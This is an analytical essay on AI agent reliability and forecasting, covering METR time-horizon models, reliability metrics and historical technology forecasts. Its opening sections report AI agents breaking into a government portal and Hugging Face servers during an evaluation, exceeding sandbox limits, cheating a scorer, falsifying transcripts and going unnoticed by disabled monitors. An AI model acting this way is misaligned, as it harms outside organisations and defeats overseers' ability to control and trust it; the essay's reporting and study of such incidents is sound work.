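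The agent was unreliable in the sense used here because it did something its users had not intended. Marles compared the portal's security to a fence that was not particularly high, and said his concern was that the agent had climbed it without being asked. A less capable or more reliable agent would not have obtained the data.

The break-in also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Australian agencies had not detected it.

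### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many of them worked together and attacked outside companies, chiefly Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

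According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging platform and other systems. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services and later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the incident delayed some of its largest training runs but did not affect its products or its customers' data.

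A mistake about the scoring prolonged the attack. Many of the agents had problems that were impossible to solve in the intended way, because the test's writers had not realised that the weakness in question could not be exploited. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer would reject it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer was obtained, so the agents continued the attack "for no improvement on evaluation score".

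OpenAI considers the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, an agent that understood its situation correctly would have had much less reason to continue. A reliable agent would have reported that the problem was impossible and stopped.

METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These findings are hard to reconcile with LeCun's comment that the agents did exactly what people had asked.

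The harm assumption fails differently here than in the espionage campaign, where the attackers tolerated errors because the successes were valuable. At Hugging Face, the errors themselves led to the harm. In the earlier formula for danger, the harm done by each failure (F) used to be close to zero for a language model, because a chatbot that misunderstood its task only gave a bad answer. An agent with the same misunderstanding, more skill and many chances to act can break into a company. Marcus had warned of roughly this in 2025.

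The number of agents mattered as well. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were less than 4% of the total. Someone who tested a single agent would probably have seen nothing alarming. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But the public runs far more agents than OpenAI did in the test.

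Here too, the attack was conspicuous, but the people responsible for the agents were slow to notice. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who say OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it had been contained and the FBI alerted. OpenAI says the system it uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests.

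METR's account has limits. It covers only about a week, and the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

### How common such incidents are

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Two days earlier, AISI's security team had noticed unusual data transfers during an AISI evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After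 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Serious incidents are probably very rare per run, since OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. But they may be more common than the counts suggest, given how long the known ones went unnoticed.

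It is also unclear whether better models will cause fewer break-ins. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The finding covers one type of attack in one set of simulations, but it means that an agent can get better at difficult tasks without becoming more likely to stay within its instructions.

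## How fast AI agents are becoming reliable

The persistence assumption predicted break-ins poorly, but hacking is only one of the things AI agents do. Borella expects errors to last because he thinks making language models larger will bring diminishing returns. If he is right, agents' *time horizons*, the length of tasks they can complete at a stated success rate, should be levelling off.

### How METR measures a time horizon

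METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For some tasks it has to estimate the time. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and a model typically attempted each task eight times (METR, 2026).

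For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time t, the curve gives

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

When t equals T, the success rate is one half, so T is the 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter than T.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Such an agent cannot necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's professionals come to each task with little background, like new hires, and need longer than someone who already knows the project.

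METR's estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In the original study, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they suspected growth had sped up in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January and got the same long-run figure, 196 days. At that pace the horizon would have been eight or nine hours by November 2026.

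METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, taking the figure for GPT-6 Astra from The Information. This is consistent with the table, where a rise from 59 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 3.7 months. Returns have not diminished, at least on these tasks.

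### How far to trust the trend

The individual horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take people. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite covers longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

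The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could also change the doubling time.

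A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Every horizon in the table is longer than 30 minutes, so this easier range can't explain the growth there.

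### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and GPT-5's was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. But the ratio varies between models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an outstanding 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

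METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time if 1% of the tasks were broken. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at nearly the same rate.

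In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a way to calculate the missing figure. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. A two-hour task is then two one-hour tasks in a row, so the agent's success rate on it is the square of its rate on one hour. In general, if S(t) is the success rate on a task of length t,

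S(t₁ + t₂) = S(t₁) × S(t₂)

Only an exponential curve has this property. Since the agent succeeds half the time at length T, the curve must be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for a chained task, with minutes as the steps. It also describes radioactive decay, and T is the agent's half-life. To find the horizon for any success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and solve:

t = T × log₂(1/q)

For 80% reliability, this gives a horizon of 0.32 T, about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it gives 0.0145 T, about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

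The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The model predicts 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15, a difference within the margin of error. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, and METR measured 25.

### Long successes and short failures

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a correction from Gus Hamilton, who had reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve:

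S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. K has hardly changed over the years, even though T has grown enormously.

The new exponent makes agents better at long tasks and worse at short ones than the half-life model implies:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 |
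|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 20% | 15% |
| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/420 | 1/1,160 |

METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which falls between the 21 minutes predicted with a k of 0.6 and the 27 minutes predicted with a k of 0.7.

One explanation for a low k is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this kind of curve even if the agent had a constant failure rate on each one. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its errors were therefore far from independent, so repeated attempts would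 help less than the simple formula suggests. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, ten tries would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 67%, compared with 99.9% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a k of 0.6, an agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. It would still complete a week's work half the time, though people who saw it bungle a five-minute errand might reasonably doubt that. Short tasks are not a reliable guide to long ones for these agents, so the inference from Coulter's punctuation to the limits of AI doesn't hold for them.

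The two-minute figure is very uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, which here would be 40 minutes. He slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but concludes that nobody knows which is right. There is reason to distrust Hamilton's curve at the extremes. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and with their k of about 0.37, the formula implies that they are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second.

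Either way, errors on any given task become rarer as T grows and k stays fixed. On short tasks the error rate is roughly proportional to (1/T)^k, so if T doubles every 3.6 months and k is 0.6, errors halve about every six months. On a one-hour task, the formula gives a failure rate of about 34% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-6 Astra, 15 months later. The persistence assumption is wrong about these tasks, but on the same assumptions the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three years after the 50% horizon does, which is a meaningful delay for anyone whose plan needs nearly every step to work.

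### Consistency and predictability

Success rates leave out a good deal of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and defined twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Newer models compared with older ones |
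|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and a similar cost | Little better |
| Robustness | Coping with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Modestly better at rewording; most models already coped with the rest |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but often no better at telling its successes from its failures |
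| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

The researchers tested agents on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also gave it five rewordings of each instruction and, in a separate test, made its tools fail 20% of the time. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones.

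This sounds like strong support for the persistence assumption, but the scores deliberately separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. Suppose an old model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, while a new one always solves 70% and never solves the rest. Both get a perfect consistency score, even though the failure rate has fallen from 70% to 30%. The finding is therefore compatible with a rapid fall in the error rate, but it shows that users still have trouble knowing which errors to expect.

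Inconsistency matters most where nobody checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Inconsistency matters much less to someone who can easily test every result, as the spies in 2025 could test a password.

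The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Tests and real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, involve no other people and have answers that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

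OpenAI has found a similar gap. According to Faisal, the company reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office. They included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

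### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is large enough to discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares horizons at 80% success. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates are 41 times higher for Google's model and 33 times higher for OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

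The real-work figures come from the two companies' own data on how their staff use AI. With a k of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 45 minutes, far shorter than the working week METR found for GPT-6 Astra. The other side of the comparison is less reliable. Naam answers three objections in an addendum.

One possibility is that he used the wrong measure. He derived his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and not from METR measurements. Any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap, and OpenAI's own report confirms that a gap exists.

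Other critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam examined. Epoch's index offers some evidence against this, since one of the two leading models on it is OpenAI's. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much Anthropic's models are speeding up its research.

The objection about impossible tasks may be the most important one for the 80% figures. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or that an agent lacks the access to do. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a k of 0.6, that makes the measured 80% horizon almost nine times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably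 not all of it.

If Naam is right about the size of the gap, his evidence on how reliable agents are now and how fast they are improving gives a sceptic grounds to expect dependable agents years later than METR's chart suggests. The real-work figures would support the persistence assumption only if they stayed where they are, but by Naam's own account OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, though more slowly than the forecasts implied.

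### Work that calls for judgement

Progress has been slowest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's November update included several such tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

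Models also show signs of improvement at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". It is hard to predict when models will design evaluations well, because there are so few tasks and no agreed unit of progress.

The likely reason for the difference is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. An agent's poor judgement is therefore weak evidence about its future skill at harmful acts that a program can score. For example, a program can check whether a stolen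 password opens an account, so companies can train agents to break in, or to test defences, without first teaching them good judgement.

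## How forecasts from early performance have turned out

METR and its critics both forecast the progress of AI agents by extending a trend. Researchers have tested that method most thoroughly on the cost of ordinary products, because companies and governments have recorded costs for decades.

A technology's early cost is, on its own, a poor guide to its later cost. Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. Nuclear electricity, by contrast, became two or three times more expensive. Someone who ruled out solar power in 1956 because of its price would have been right for decades, but the price eventually fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation.

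### Laws of falling cost

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws of falling cost. They had between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Two of the laws matter most here. The general form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by the same percentage every year:

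cost = B × e^(−mt)

Theodore Wright proposed the other in 1936, for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made, x, doubles:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Forecasters call this an *experience curve*. It has the same form as Duane's model of reliability growth but uses units produced instead of hours of testing.

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by fitting each one to the data up to some earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Another law, which combined these two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

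Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production grows 30% a year. Cost then falls about 8% every year, which is the kind of constant yearly rate that Moore's law describes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law performed only slightly better, and that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

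When people stop making a technology, such as the rigid airship, Wright's law implies that it stops getting cheaper, while Moore's law implies that it continues to. Nagy and colleagues had few examples of falling production, so their data can hardly settle which law is right.

### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and assumed that

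y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, negative if the cost is falling, and n(t) is a random shock of typical size K. In this model, called a *random walk with drift*, each shock is permanent, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value of y and add τ times the average change over the last m years. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is then

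(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate over the years. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, since a small mistake about the yearly change grows with every year of the forecast. More past data reduces only the second kind of error. The fraction at the front accounts for K being an estimate.

Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

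| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about eight, and one based on 33 yearly changes by a factor of about 2.4.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a correlation between one year's shock and the next, and the improved model fitted well. Beyond about 11 years there was some sign that costs fell more slowly than forecast, though there is little data for horizons that long.

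Their worked example is the price of solar panels in 2030, seen from 2013. The price had been falling about 10% a year, so the central forecast is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 a watt

With the correlation included, the typical error in the logarithm of the price after 17 years is about 1.03, so the 95% range for the price in 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. There is roughly a 5% chance that panels will cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013, compared with 1.3% if the correlation is left out. Even after 33 years of fairly steady progress, the forecast range extends from a collapse in price to a modest rise.

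### Why error rates may behave differently

None of this work measured reliability. Nagy and colleagues used cost because it let them compare very different technologies, and they acknowledged that no single number captures performance. Their results may not apply to error rates.

A company knows what its products cost and gains from every saving, but it may not know how often they fail. Bomber Command didn't know how often its crews missed their targets until it fitted cameras to its aircraft. Developers can also offset an improvement in reliability by attempting something harder. Waymo's rate of disengagements rose when it moved more of its testing into San Francisco, although its software was probably getting better. A 50% fall in cost is worth about the same whatever the starting point, whereas halving a quantum computer's error rate can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on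 which side of the error-correction threshold it starts.

The difficulty of estimating a trend from a short record does carry over, since it would affect any noisy series, and it is worst when a technology is new. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, adds that forecasters can agree on the rate of learning and still get very different projections because they assume different things, such as whether experience in one country lowers costs in another.

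### How expert forecasts have scored

Other researchers have checked old expert predictions against what happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy.

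In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, using five sources that included a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged these predictions for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

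| Study | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300 about technology | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 on various subjects, ten years or more ahead | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Review of Kahn and Wiener | 100 innovations by 2000 | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 about military technology in 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it or it had appeared years before 2020. Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as a failure if the technology arrived much earlier than predicted. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction.

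The studies agree more on which subjects are easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing, computing and communications scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. One possible reason is that the cost of computing was already visibly falling in 1967 and kept falling for decades.

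Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on polling experts succeeded 16% of the time. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the difference may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general.

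### Too fast or too slow

Both Fye and Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But this comparison leaves out predicted events that never happened, which are the worst cases of optimism, because their lateness can't be measured. More than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" had not appeared by 2000. Optimism has also been common in particular industries. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* criticises MIT's *Technology Review* for its poor record in picking breakthrough technologies. Most forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 were also too optimistic.

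Forecasts for other energy technologies erred in the opposite direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) examines forecasts of 2019 costs for six technologies, made up to ten years earlier. Some came from experts, who gave a range of likely costs, and others from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The models used by energy planners did even worse. They had typically assumed that solar costs would fall 2.6% a year in the 2010s, but costs fell about 15% a year, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*.

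CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warn against generalising from this. The six technologies shared the same decade and often the same government support, so they provide fewer than six independent tests.

Forecasts may be more accurate if experts are asked about the technology's design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Analysts then project its costs from how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, wind turbines and concentrating solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. This fits what happened with the aeroplane and the airship, where the small, cheap machine improved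 faster than the huge, expensive one.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from that study or any of the others.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. In 1964, for example, experts predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, and Mullins could verify only 57% of those she studied.

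Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. There is usually no way to tell how hard the questions were, either. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion, so a success rate means little without a comparison, such as the score of someone who extended the existing trend. Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find her version of a random guess convincing. He adds that most forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their predictions.

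These objections are strongest against the success rates in the table and weaker against the work on costs, where the quantities are precise and Farmer and Lafond calculated in advance how large the errors should be. None of these studies separates out the forecasts that were based on early failures, so none tests the persistence assumption directly.

### Two old verdicts on AI

Two well-known judgements from the 1960s were based on AI's early mistakes. The first was about machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, a leader of the project, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

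A decade later, American agencies that had paid for the research asked a committee to review it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, published *Language and Machines* in 1966. The committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended that the government support both basic research on language and tools to help human translators.

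The committee was right for decades. Translation systems found some uses in the 1970s, such as Canadian weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and a fixed style, but people who wanted a readable translation of an ordinary document still needed a human translator. Free online translation became popular in the 2000s, and its quality improved greatly after Google switched to neural networks in 2016. The committee had said only that nobody could see when the errors would end.

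ALPAC may also have helped make its forecast come true, because American funding for machine translation mostly ended after the report. The loss of funding was probably not the main reason for the delay, since researchers in other countries kept working and did not solve the problem either. The methods that eventually succeeded needed huge collections of translated text and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966.

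The second verdict is from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a celebrated chess program in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He thought this reflected a deep difference between good players, who notice at once which part of the board matters, and computers, which have to count through far too many possible moves.

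In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program also won some tournament games against amateurs. Dreyfus later protested that he had only described the programs of the time. That is fair for his remark about amateurs, but his explanation implied that counting through moves would not take computers very far. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was arguably right about how people play, but the machine could win in another way.

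His opponents were wrong too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

In the mid-1960s, chess programs and translation programs made equally embarrassing errors. Chess programs improved much sooner, probably because a computer can store the complete rules and every game ends in a clear score. Programmers also knew that a faster computer would let the same program look further ahead. Translation programs had no such score, and faster computers alone helped them little. An observer might have noticed these differences at the time, though they are easier to see now. Neither example tests the harm assumption, because bad chess and translation programs were both fairly harmless.

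### The record of recent AI forecasts

Forecasters in the 2020s have usually given probabilities and dates, which avoids some of Muehlhauser's objections. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions about politics and economics.

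By 2025, enough of the questions had come due for the institute to check the forecasts, and it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

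The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk. Having foreseen faster progress in AI did not show that a person's estimates of its danger were better.

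The institute's 2025 study of biological risk also shows the difference between forecasting capability and forecasting harm. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters around the start of that year. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. But in a comparison that the institute arranged with the biosecurity group SecureBio, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team.

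Within months of the experts' answers, their forecast of when the capability would arrive had therefore proved at least five years too late. Nobody can yet check their estimate of the harm. If the true annual chance of an epidemic were 1.5%, there would still be about an 86% chance of none in ten years, so a decade without one would barely help distinguish 1.5% from 0.3%. Experts can also expect a model to pass a written test later than it does and still overestimate how much passing it would help a would-be attacker.

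The institute has since begun surveying a panel of more than 300 AI experts repeatedly, but many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040.

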